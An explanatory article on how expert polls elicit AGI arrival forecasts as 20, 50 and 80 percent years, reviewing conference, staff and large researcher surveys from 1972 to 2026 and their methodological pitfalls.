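# Polling Experts on When AGI Will Arrive: How the 20, 50 and 80 Percent Years Are Asked For and What They Show

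## What does a poll of AGI timelines ask, and what is a "50 percent year"?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all intellectual or economic work. Researchers call forecasts of its arrival "AGI timelines", and one way to get one is to poll people. The poll may be a show of hands in a conference room, a form circulated among staff, or a survey sent to thousands of researchers who have published AI papers. A year alone is not very useful, so pollsters usually pair it with a probability, such as "a 50 percent chance by 2036".

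People want these dates because they have to make decisions before they know when AGI will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mention government officials setting policy, investors allocating capital and laboratory leaders planning research in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. These people need different numbers. An official who would be unprepared for an early arrival cares about the year by which the chance reaches 20 percent, even if she thinks AGI is more likely to arrive later. Someone considering a project that is worthwhile only if AGI arrives late wants to know how likely it is to be decades away.

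It is less clear whether AI researchers are the right people to ask. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a large repeated survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the third round, argues that researchers' familiarity with the technology lets them make educated guesses, but concedes that they are experts in AI and not in forecasting. The paper on the first round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), cites a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It responds that technical progress in many fields has been impressively regular over long periods, even where nobody could foresee individual breakthroughs. That regularity helps with predicting trends but helps less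 with AGI, because respondents must also judge how far along the trend AGI lies.

### Turning a judgement into numbers

Polls of AGI timelines are a form of expert elicitation, which Morgan's talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity", often in the form of probabilities. Morgan is an engineer who has run many such exercises with climate scientists. Analysts use elicitation when data cannot settle a question in time. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) describes its use in health care when trial evidence does not exist or comes from the wrong group of patients. AGI is an extreme case because there are no past arrivals from which to compute a frequency.

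Probability in these polls means a degree of belief, an idea that O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, traces back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926. A degree of belief can be defined by comparing bets. A person who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 20 percent should be just as willing to bet on that as on drawing a red ball from a bag of 20 red and 80 white ones. The number is personal, but it has to obey the laws of probability, so nobody can coherently give AGI a 40 percent chance of having arrived by 2035 and a 30 percent chance by 2040.

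Polls ask for numbers because people mean different things by words like "likely" and "unlikely". Morgan reports that when members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers to such words, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied across four orders of magnitude, even though they were a small group of specialists who were used to working together on risk.

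Morgan illustrates a proper elicitation by asking a colleague how long the drive to the airport takes. He first sets the conditions, which are normal traffic and no major accidents, ice storm or presidential motorcade. Then he asks for the longest the drive could take. The colleague says 45 minutes, remembers under questioning that it once took 60, and raises his maximum to 65. His minimum is between 25 and 30. Morgan then asks for the chance that the drive takes less than 60 minutes (98 percent) and the chance that it takes more than 40 (65 percent). He continues until he has enough points to draw a curve. He asks for the best guess last because people who start from one number tend to stay too close to it, a bias called anchoring.

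AGI pollsters borrow the questions from this practice but mostly leave out the interviewer. Grace and Salvatier's team kept their whole online questionnaire to about 12 minutes, with no interviewer to question the answers. Under such conditions, people may not distinguish finely between percentages. O'Hagan asked participants in one of his courses to imagine a taxi ride to Heathrow. Some were first asked for a time they were 95 percent confident the ride would beat, others for a time they were "almost sure" it would beat. Both groups gave about 90 minutes on average. He warns that this was a single small sample, but a respondent who reads "80 percent" as "pretty likely" will give a year by which AGI seems pretty likely, which may not be the year by which they think it has an 80 percent chance of arriving.

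### The curve and the years on it

Suppose that T is the year in which AGI first exists. A person's beliefs about T make up a curve, which statisticians call a cumulative distribution function:

F(t) = the probability that T is no later than year t

The curve F(t) starts near zero and never falls. The *p percent year* is the year in which F(t) reaches p percent. For example, the 50 percent year is the year in which it reaches one half.

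Take an invented respondent, Dana, who gives 2030, 2036 and 2056 as her 20, 50 and 80 percent years. Let "by 2030" mean by the end of 2030, which the bare words leave open. Her three answers cut the future into four stretches:

| When AGI first exists | Dana's probability |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 20% |
| 2031 to 2036 | 30% |
| 2037 to 2056 | 30% |
| After 2056, or never | 20% |

Dana's 20 percent year is 2030, meaning she thinks there is a one in five chance that AGI will arrive by then. She considers this a real possibility, but thinks it probably won't happen. Her estimate allows for either outcome, so one outcome can't prove it right or wrong. It also can't be checked against a long run of identical cases, because the event can happen only once.

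Dana's 50 percent year, 2036, is the easiest to misread. It means she thinks AGI is as likely as not to exist by the end of 2036, not that she predicts it will arrive that year. 2036 also isn't necessarily the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. The most likely year is the one in which her curve rises fastest, and on average it rises faster in the six years up to 2036 than in the twenty years after.

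Dana's 80 percent year is 2056, which means she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AGI will have arrived by then. The remaining 20 percent covers all later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that nobody ever builds AGI has no 80 percent year, because their probability of arrival never rises above 70 percent. If a form requires them to enter a year anyway, their answer will be either meaningless or very large.

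"2036" alone would leave out most of what Dana believes. For this reason, Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI answers, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), advises against reducing such results to the 50 percent year. It suggests giving the 20 and 80 percent years even in a one-sentence summary.

A 50 percent year is only meaningful once AGI has been defined. Sarma and colleagues call AGI "not a single, well-defined threshold" but a family of related concepts, and a respondent's years depend on which concept the poll uses. If Dana expects software to handle all desk work long before robots can rewire a house, her 50 percent year for "all desk work" will be earlier than her year for "all work". Answers also depend on the conditions the poll sets. Grace and Stewart's team asked about machines that outperform people at every task and told respondents to assume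 that science continues without major disruption. A respondent who fears a great war should ignore that risk in her answer, so her years will be earlier than the ones she would plan her life around.

### Naming the probability or naming the year

Pollsters can get points on Dana's curve in two ways. With a *fixed-probabilities question*, they ask for the years by which Dana gives AGI a 20, 50 and 80 percent chance of existing. With a *fixed-years question*, they ask how likely Dana thinks it is that AGI will exist by 2030, by 2036 and by 2056.

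The choice is much older than AGI polling. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review of how statisticians question experts, describes the same two options for any uncertain quantity, such as a patient's risk of blood clots. The statistician can fix the probability and ask for the value, or fix the value and ask for the probability.

Dana's forecast can be drawn as a curve on a graph with years along the bottom and probability up the side. In the fixed-probabilities question, the pollster gives her a probability and asks for the year when her curve reaches it. In the fixed-years question, the pollster gives her a year and asks for the probability. If she is consistent, she answers "2036" when given 50 percent and "50 percent" when given 2036, and both answers mark the same point on the curve. If given 2045, she would have to answer between 50 and 80 percent,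 because her curve passes through 50 percent in 2036 and 80 percent in 2056 and never falls. Grace and Salvatier's team call the two forms "logically equivalent", except that they may sample different points on the curve.

Suppose Dana names 2036 as her 50 percent year and a week later, with no news in between, puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 35 percent. Her answers imply two different probability curves. Either at least one answer does not reflect her belief, or she had no settled belief and made up a number to suit the question. Respondents tend to give different forecasts when asked for a year than when asked for a probability, so comparing two polls requires checking which question each one used.

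ESPAI asks the question both ways. Grace and Stewart's team gave half of their respondents the probabilities 10, 50 and 90 percent and asked for years. They gave the other half future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for probabilities. The analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. Each respondent kept the same form throughout the questionnaire, which avoids confusion but means the results can only show whether the two groups disagree, not whether one person would answer the two forms inconsistently.

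### Uncertainty, disagreement and sampling error

When a poll has many respondents, a width on a chart can represent three different things, which press reports tend to conflate. *Uncertainty* is the spread within one person's forecast, such as the 26 years between Dana's 20 and 80 percent years. *Disagreement* is the spread between people's forecasts. *Sampling error* is how much the group's average might have differed if the poll had happened to reach other respondents.

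Two imaginary rooms of a hundred people show how easy it is to mistake uncertainty for disagreement. In the first, everyone has exactly Dana's curve. In the second, everyone is certain of their answer. Twenty people expect AGI on a particular date up to 2030, thirty on a date from 2031 to 2036, thirty on a date from 2037 to 2056, and twenty later or never. Averaging the probabilities for each year gives the same result in both rooms, with 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2036 and 80 percent by 2056. Yet the people in the first room agree completely and are very unsure, while those in the second are certain and mostly disagree. O'Hagan suggests asking of any such combined forecast, "Whose probability distribution is this?" In the second room it is nobody's, because no one there would give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2036.

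Sampling error is different again because it shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the second room is a random draw from a huge population of equally certain people, half of whom expect AGI by 2036. A sample of 100 would usually put the average probability for 2036 within about 10 percentage points of the true 50. With 400 people the margin falls to about 5 points, and with 2,500 to about 2. A chart of that last poll would show a thin band around the average, even though every respondent had said either 0 or 100 percent. In a population where everyone gave Dana's answer, sampling error would be zero at any sample size, but each person would still be as unsure about AGI as Dana is.

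Survey teams say this in their captions. When the band around the average forecast narrowed between two ESPAI rounds, Grace and Stewart's team pointed out that the later sample was about four times as large and that respondents' predictions had not converged. Analysts usually draw such a band with the bootstrap, which means redrawing respondents at random from the survey's own sample thousands of times and measuring how much the average varies. Adamczewski thinks casual readers may still mistake the band for the range of expert opinion. He leaves it out of his own charts and shades the middle half of the individual curves instead, because a band containing 95 percent of them would cover almost the entire plot.

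Sampling error also applies only when someone has drawn a sample, and classical elicitation doesn't draw one. Morgan chooses experts to cover the range of responsible views in a field, not to represent its members in proportion, and Bojke and colleagues found that published guidelines agree on using just five to ten experts. The large AGI surveys use an elicitor's questions and a pollster's sample, so a margin of error makes sense for them as long as the people who reply resemble the people who don't. A margin of error doesn't make sense for a show of hands at a talk, because whoever came is not a sample from a defined population.

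## What have polls of conference rooms and research staff found?

Researchers have polled one another about human-level AI since at least 1972, often because a group of them happened to be in one place. The polls below used thresholds of 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent, or no threshold at all, so none of them gives a 20 or 80 percent year.

### Picking a date from a list, 1972 and 2006

The earliest known poll comes from Donald Michie, who directed a department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, plotted the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. He based the article on lectures he gave in London in November 1972, but the 67 were not his audience.

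AI Impacts, the research group that runs ESPAI, catalogues such polls. Its *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie ran this one himself. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, used the Rockefeller Foundation's archive to trace the form to him. Michie had first tried it in June 1972 at a meeting on Lake Como about the social implications of machine intelligence. Participants had to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, when machines would have "intelligence approximating that of adult humans". Each participant got one copy for the first day and one for the last, which would have let Michie see whether five days of discussion changed anyone's mind.

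Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, read five points off Michie's graph: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They label these as percentages, but the figures add up to 62. The figures are probably head counts, which would mean that 62 of the 67 computer scientists answered this question. On that reading, 29 percent chose twenty years or less, 31 percent chose fifty and 40 percent chose more than fifty. The middle respondent chose fifty years, or 2022, which is also the median in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*. That date is imprecise because the graph has no point between twenty and fifty years, so someone who expected human-level machines in 35 years presumably had to round.

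Early AI researchers have a reputation for absurd optimism. As AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out, these 67 don't fit it.

In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference held fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. Participants used wireless devices to vote on 39 multiple-choice questions over three days. The organisers never published the votes, but Müller had attended, and he and Bostrom later obtained them and published three of the results. One question was about how soon, at the earliest, machines could simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 6 chose "within 10 years", 3 chose 11 to 25 years, 14 chose 26 to 50 years, 50 (41 percent) chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never".

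This result may overstate how sceptical the experts were. The conference included every living participant of the 1956 workshop, but also a group of graduate students funded by the US military's research agency. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about whether machines could be conscious. "Every other aspect of human intelligence" is also a very high bar. In a vote the same day on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, only 14 percent of 110 voters said never. The two results are consistent, because a person can believe that neuroscience will get that far and still doubt that any machine will reproduce everything a mind does.

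Neither Michie nor the Dartmouth organisers specified a probability, so nobody can convert their results into 50 percent years. Two voters who put the chance of human-level machines arriving within fifty years at 55 percent and 95 percent could have ticked the same box. A voter who ticked "never" might have been certain, or might only have thought it more likely than not.

### Adding probabilities, 2009 and 2011

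Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel named probabilities in a paper questionnaire they gave to 21 attendees of AGI-09, a 2009 conference for people working directly towards AGI. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists eleven academics, including six PhD students, as well as six people who led research at independent AI organisations or information technology organisations, two corporate researchers, a non-profit administrator and a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. Müller and Bostrom add that the answers were not anonymous and that nobody knows the response rate.

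One question was when AI would pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to converse in writing well enough to pass for a person. The median answers were 2020 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent.

The 2040 figure comes from participants' "best estimates", which the questionnaire asked for along with their 10, 25, 75 and 90 percent years. AI Impacts treats the best estimate as the 50 percent year. Most of the answers fit that reading, though one participant seems to have meant something else. A best estimate could also mean the single most likely year, which, as with Dana, may differ from the year a person's curve reaches 50 percent.

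Some participants asked which Turing test was meant. The researchers told them to assume an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one through tricks. Participants who didn't ask may have had the easier test in mind. Participants also gave years for an AI that passes third grade, the school year of eight- and nine-year-olds, and for one that does research worthy of a Nobel Prize. They hardly agreed on the order of these milestones. Imagining an extra $100 billion of funding (or $1 billion, on forms with a typing error) changed their dates by only a few years.

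On 16 January 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford polled attendees at its own conference on machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 paper forms and put the response rate at about 41 percent, which implies roughly 85 attendees. The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that such a machine would exist, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. They could also answer "never".

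| Poll and milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09: third grade | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| AGI-09: Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-09: Nobel-quality research | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Oxford 2011: human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

The answers behind the Oxford medians varied widely. The middle half of the answers for the 50 percent year ran from 2040 to 2080. For the 90 percent year it ran from 2100 to 2250, and the latest answer was the year 10,000. Most people rounded to the nearest decade, so a gap of two or three years between this poll and another means little.

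Five of the 35 respondents could not give a 90 percent year. Two implied that human-level machines were impossible, and three put the chance that anyone ever builds them between 50 and 90 percent. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated their medians from the remaining answers. If they had counted those five as later than all the other answers, the median 90 percent year would have been between 2150 and 2250 instead of 2150.

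On the same form, respondents gave the probability that IBM's computer Watson would beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median was 64.5 percent overall and 50 percent among philosophers. Watson won. One event can't show whether people are good forecasters, but the respondents were only mildly confident about an imminent contest between a finished machine and two known opponents.

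Sandberg and Bostrom recommend taking the exercise with "a large grain of salt", because the group was self-selected and small, and included visiting groups whose members probably shared opinions. Polling more people would not have fixed the self-selection. They compare their results with Bruce Klein's 2007 poll, which had a median between 2030 and 2050 and was, they say, dominated by AI optimists. AI Impacts counts 888 respondents in Klein's poll, about 25 times as many as at Oxford. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom reused the Oxford poll's three thresholds in a larger poll by email.

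### A conference and a book, 2018

In August 2018 the companies GoodAI and SingularityNET polled attendees of a conference on human-level AI in Prague. World Economic Forum (2018) reported that 37 percent expected human-level AI within 10 years, another 28 percent thought it would take 20, and 2 percent thought it would never exist. Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) reported what is plainly the same leading result as "within five to ten years". A person who expected human-level AI in three years would be part of the 37 percent under the first description but not under the second.

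The two accounts also differ on what the attendees were predicting. Future Timeline calls it AGI, while the World Economic Forum's article calls it human-level AI, which it says some people consider the same as AGI and others the last step before it. The three percentages add up to 67, so a third of the respondents gave some other answer.

The writer Martin Ford polled a more eminent group that year, one person at a time. For *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Ford (2018) asked each of them for a best guess at the date when there would be "at least a 50 percent probability" of AGI or human-level AI. According to The Verge (2018), he asked 23 people, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Eighteen answered, and their answers averaged 2099.

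A single guess can move that average by several years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest year, 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest, 2200. They were the only two who let Ford attach their names to their guesses. Without Brooks the average would be about 2093, and without Kurzweil about 2103. Ford's average is also a mean, while the Oxford figure of 2050 is a median. A few very late guesses can raise a mean by decades without changing the median, so the 49 years between the two figures don't measure how much more pessimistic Ford's interviewees were.

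Five people would not name a year despite what Ford calls his "best persuasive efforts". Many interviewees said that the path to AGI was highly uncertain, with an unknown number of hurdles. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, told him that a numerical prediction felt futile because the missing breakthroughs didn't depend on larger datasets or faster machines. Ford also suspected that some people stayed anonymous because they had given early dates and didn't want to be held to their guesses later.

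### Sliders on a screen, 2023 and 2025

Conjecture (2023), an AI safety company in London, polled its staff in April 2023. Twenty-three people replied, and 18 of them answered the question about AGI. One of the other five rejected the question's premise. The company borrowed the definition of AGI and the question format from Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts. Employees adjusted a probability curve instead of typing in a year, and the company took each person's 25, 50 and 75 percent years from the curve.

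The staff's 50 percent years ranged from 2027 to 2035, and most people chose either 2030 or 2035. Nobody's 25 percent year was later than 2030. The median 75 percent year was 2039, but individual answers ranged from 2029 to 2300, so anyone who saw only the 50 percent years would wrongly think the staff nearly agreed on when AGI will arrive.

Conjecture doubts part of its own result. The company thinks its employees probably anchored on 2031, which Metaculus's users were forecasting at the time. It also suspects that they set the middle of the curve more carefully than the ends, since the slider even let them assign some probability to AGI having already arrived. If so, the 2300 figure may reflect the software as much as the employees' beliefs.

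In late 2025 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, posted *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*. One question was when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that human experts do today. Voters gave the median year of their probability distribution, which is a 50 percent year, by moving a marker to one of 21 positions on a slider. The first five positions were the years 2026 to 2030, the next five were 2032, 2035, 2037, 2040 and 2045, and the middle one was 2050. The last ten began at 2060 and ended with 2300, "later" and "never".

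The median vote was 2035. Voters couldn't choose 2034, and the poll's author estimates that the median would have been about 2034 on a continuous scale. About 15 percent of voters chose 2030 or earlier. The votes were harder to read because the software couldn't display dates. For example, the site labelled one commenter's vote for 2029 as "70% 2026".

The author also asked when the world would "get crazy", with examples such as unemployment above 20 percent in most countries, and the median was again 2035. When the author matched each person's two answers, the typical gap between AGI and the craziness was about three years. The gap between the group medians was only about one year, using the adjusted median of 2034 for AGI. The difference between two group medians can differ from the gap that a typical member expects, even when the same people answered both questions.

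One commenter couldn't vote because the poll asked for a median year over a range of more than 275 years, and they said they had no idea how to produce one. They drew a random number and got 2158, drew again and got 2083, and could not say which was the better forecast. Yet they readily put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. The poll's slider didn't record that opinion, though a fixed-years question would have.

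### The Summit on Existential Security, February 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small gathering that the Centre for Effective Altruism holds for leaders in work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. In a poll before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees for the year by which they thought there was a 50 percent chance that AGI would exist. An optional second question asked for the 25 percent year.

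The organisers defined AGI as an AI system or collection of systems that can fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counted if machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, even if no employer had replaced anyone. The organisers published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

| | 50 percent year | 25 percent year |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 59 | 48 |
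| Median | 2033 | 2030 |
| Mean | 2034.3 | 2030.0 |
| Middle half of answers | 2031 to 2036 | 2028 to 2031 |
| Full range | 2027 to 2045 | 2026 to 2040 |

The organisers also reported that 22 percent of respondents gave at least even odds that AGI would arrive by 2030, and 73 percent gave at least even odds that it would arrive by 2035. These are shares of people, 13 and 43 out of 59. The second is easy to misquote as a 73 percent chance of AGI by 2035. A respondent whose 50 percent year is 2035 counts towards the 73 percent but thinks there is an even chance that AGI will arrive later.

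The three-year gap between the two medians doesn't describe a typical respondent either. Eleven people skipped the 25 percent question, so the medians come from different groups, and the forum poll showed that subtracting one median from another can mislead even when the same people answer both questions.

Several respondents said they gave later dates because of physical work. One would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, and expected robots to be the bottleneck for the last roles. Another thought that more than 10 percent of roles, such as barber and restaurant server, are manual or otherwise need a human-like body.

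The Summit poll did not ask for a 75 or 80 percent year. A respondent who answered 2033 may have been nearly certain that AGI would arrive by 2036, or may have thought there was a good chance it would not have arrived by 2080, and the published figures would be the same. When the organisers posted the results online, one reader complained that the range of answers looked too narrow and pointed to two forecasters from the AI Futures Project. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's 10 and 90 percent years for superintelligence were 2027 and 2195, and Eli Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Another reader replied that each of those ranges describes one person's uncertainty, while the Summit's range shows how the 50 percent years of many people differ. The reply is correct, and it means the poll contains very little information about how uncertain its respondents were.

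The sharper dispute was about who had been invited. One critic wrote that the organisers had chosen people partly because they already shared a set of ideas, given them a reading list of memos by prominent members of the same circle, then polled them and presented the results as what leaders in AI safety think. He guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and said the results mostly amplified existing voices.

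One of the organisers accepted that the group was selected, and thought this fair for an event about existential risk, but disputed the influence of the reading list. The organisers had recommended some memos at first, but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of the recommended ones did poorly. Many attendees had probably filled in the form before they read the memos or saw the full agenda. The organiser maintained that the areas of broad consensus in the write-up roughly reflected the answers and memos, but had the overall impression that attendees' views varied widely.

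The complaint about the reading list matters less for the AGI dates than for attendees' votes on which risks deserve more money and effort. The memos in question argued for more work on the danger that people use AI to seize power. They could well sway those votes, but it is harder to see why they would change someone's 50 percent year for AGI.

Selection is a more serious problem for the dates. Another commenter observed that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to build a career in AI safety, so they are less likely to attend a summit for its leaders. A third commenter listed five schools of thought that the critic's circle leaves out, among them academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The median of 2033 is good evidence of what 59 people in this community believed in February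 2026 but poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believed, and the organisers didn't claim otherwise.

### The denominator, the wording and the abstainers

All of these polls have gaps in their records, and some of the gaps are large enough to change the result.

At the Oxford conference in 2011, about 35 of the 85 people who could have answered did. Because that is less than half, their answers put no limit on the median for the whole conference. If the other 50 all expected human-level machines later than the latest year on any form, the conference's median would also be later than that year. If they all expected them before the earliest year on any form, the median would be earlier than that year. Both cases are unlikely, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the 50 people who didn't answer.

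The Summit's organisers acknowledged that publishing only the answers of people who consented added more bias. They didn't say how many people had withheld consent or ignored the form. If there were 20 such people and none of them gave AGI even odds by 2035, the share who did would fall from 73 percent to 54 percent. If all 20 did, it would rise to 80 percent.

Turnout figures can be lost even after someone records them. AI Impacts wrote that it did not know how many people had voted at AI@50, and the web page with the results has since become inaccessible. The figure of 123 voters survives because Müller and Bostrom asked the organisers for it.

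The exact wording is also easily lost. AI Impacts gives the AI@50 question as "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?", but the version that Müller and Bostrom obtained is about the *earliest* that machines will be able to do so. Someone who votes for "more than 50 years" as the earliest date is making a stronger claim than someone who offers it as a best guess. When a poll is taken in a room, part of the question may never be written down. The AGI-09 researchers' advice about the hour-long Turing test is on record only because they chose to mention it.

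Five of Ford's 23 interviewees named no year, and five of the 23 people who returned Conjecture's form skipped the AGI question. Leaving these people out, more than a fifth in each case, makes the group look readier to forecast than it was. A person may give no year because they think no one can know, because they reject the definition, or because they give AGI less than an even chance of ever existing and so have no 50 percent year. A paper form with a "never" option and space for comments can at least separate these reasons. When a speaker calls out dates and counts hands, all of these people keep their hands down, as does anyone who wasn't listening, so the count can't distinguish between them.

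## What have the large surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels found?

Formal surveys avoid some of the gaps in the room polls because their organisers decide in advance who counts as an expert, count the invitations and publish the question wording. Two projects supply many of the dates that people now compare with room polls. ESPAI's organisers write to thousands of published AI researchers and recruit afresh for each round. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has a standing group of experts and forecasters who answer a new set of questions every month.

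### Who gets the ESPAI questionnaire

ESPAI selects experts by whether they have published. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15 percent) replied.

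This rule stops the organisers from picking people whose views they already know. But it oddly includes a student who was one of eight authors on a conference paper and excludes an engineer who builds the most advanced models at a company that rarely publishes.

To test whether money would raise the response rate, the team offered $50, or the same amount to charity, to 5 percent of the addresses and nothing to another 5 percent. The first group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the second group. Most people got four reminders in the nine days between the invitation and the deadline. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about the risks.

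In *FAQ*, a reply to common criticisms of the survey, Grace argues that a 15 percent response rate is typical or even high. She cites Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26 percent, but an expected rate of about 10 percent for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Even at a typical rate, the missing answers could move the median a long way, as they could have at the Oxford conference in 2011. ESPAI has an advantage over Oxford because its organisers know whom they invited. They looked up public details about many of the people who hadn't replied and found no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much, but those details cover things like where someone studied, not when they expect AGI.

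### What each respondent answers

While writing new questions, the team tested them on AI researchers and students, who said aloud what they thought each one meant. Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions, which keeps the survey short and lets the team compare different wordings. In 2023, about 250 people gave dates for each of 39 tasks, 774 gave dates for the full automation of labor (FAOL), and 1,714 gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

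Some critics took numbers like these to mean that most respondents had skipped the hard questions. Grace replies that, on average, 96 percent of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. People most often skipped the question of when machines would be able to do an AI researcher's job, and 90 percent still answered it.

Everyone asked about HLMI gives three points on their curve. Half of them get the fixed-years question, which asks for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Most other milestones in the survey use 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the team kept it to keep the rounds comparable.

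Survey teams have to correct or remove some answers before using them. In 2023, the team removed answers from 196 people who gave lower probabilities for later years, which is incoherent. Other people typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, and the team converted it. When someone wrote "never" or "infinity", the team entered 100 million years, which keeps the doubters in the results, unlike in the Oxford poll.

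The survey's headline date, its 50 percent year, is the year in which the average of all respondents' probability curves reaches 50 percent. Taking the median of each person's own 50 percent year, or combining the same answers in another way, can give a different date.

### ESPAI's dates for high-level machine intelligence

In the 2023 survey, the pooled forecast gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. HLMI requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition concerns what is feasible, so a respondent should name the year in which someone could build such machines, even if they expect employers to take decades to use them.

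| Survey taken in | Respondents | Answers on HLMI | 10 percent year | 50 percent year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | – | – | 2042 |

The first two rounds went only to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2022 round went to a random half of them. Expanding to six venues in 2023 doesn't seem to explain the earlier date, because NeurIPS and ICML authors in that round gave very similar answers to everyone else. The 50 percent year for 2022 also appears in print as 2059, because the result moved by a year when the team later cleaned the data slightly differently.

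None of these figures is a 20 or 80 percent year. The 2023 survey's 20 percent year must lie between 2027 and 2047, and its 80 percent year must be later than 2047, but the two headline numbers aren't enough to work out how much later. The 2016 results give some idea of how far beyond the 50 percent year the later thresholds can fall. Grace and colleagues published median answers for FAOL at all three thresholds: 50 years for a 10 percent chance, 100 years for 50 percent and 200 years for 90 percent.

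Small differences between ESPAI's dates may not mean much. The 2023 respondents also estimated when AI could solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The pooled 50 percent date was 27 years away, or about 2050, which is three years later than the date for machines that beat people at every task. The two dates could be consistent if respondents expected machines to outdo every living mathematician and still fail at problems that no mathematician has solved. It seems more likely that the two groups of respondents, one of them with only about 250 people, each answered their own question without considering how it fitted with the rest of the survey.

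Grace and colleagues also asked 671 people how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Forty-four percent said "not much", 46 percent said "a moderate amount" and 10 percent said "a lot". Since the dates they gave varied enormously, many of the people who thought they were close to the typical view must have been wrong about what their colleagues believe, or have counted large differences as small.

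### The round from December 2024

AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, about 21 months after collecting the answers. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives the size of the survey but no dates for HLMI. The dates here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a press report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

According to Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. They got 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after removing almost a quarter of the respondents, who had been invited by mistake. According to the announcement, this round was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but AI Impacts' own list of earlier rounds gives 2,778 respondents for 2023.

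The 50 percent year was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. The press report doesn't give years for other thresholds. The two questions sound nearly the same, but their dates are 56 years apart. Earlier ESPAI surveys also found a large gap (in 2023 the dates were 2047 and 2116), and the researchers say they don't know why it is so large.

They also think that people who work at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws its names from. Any sample of authors has this weakness, and it grows as more of the field's work goes unpublished. It isn't obvious whether this makes the survey's date earlier or later. Employees of these companies know the most about unreleased systems, but they may also have joined because they already expected AGI soon.

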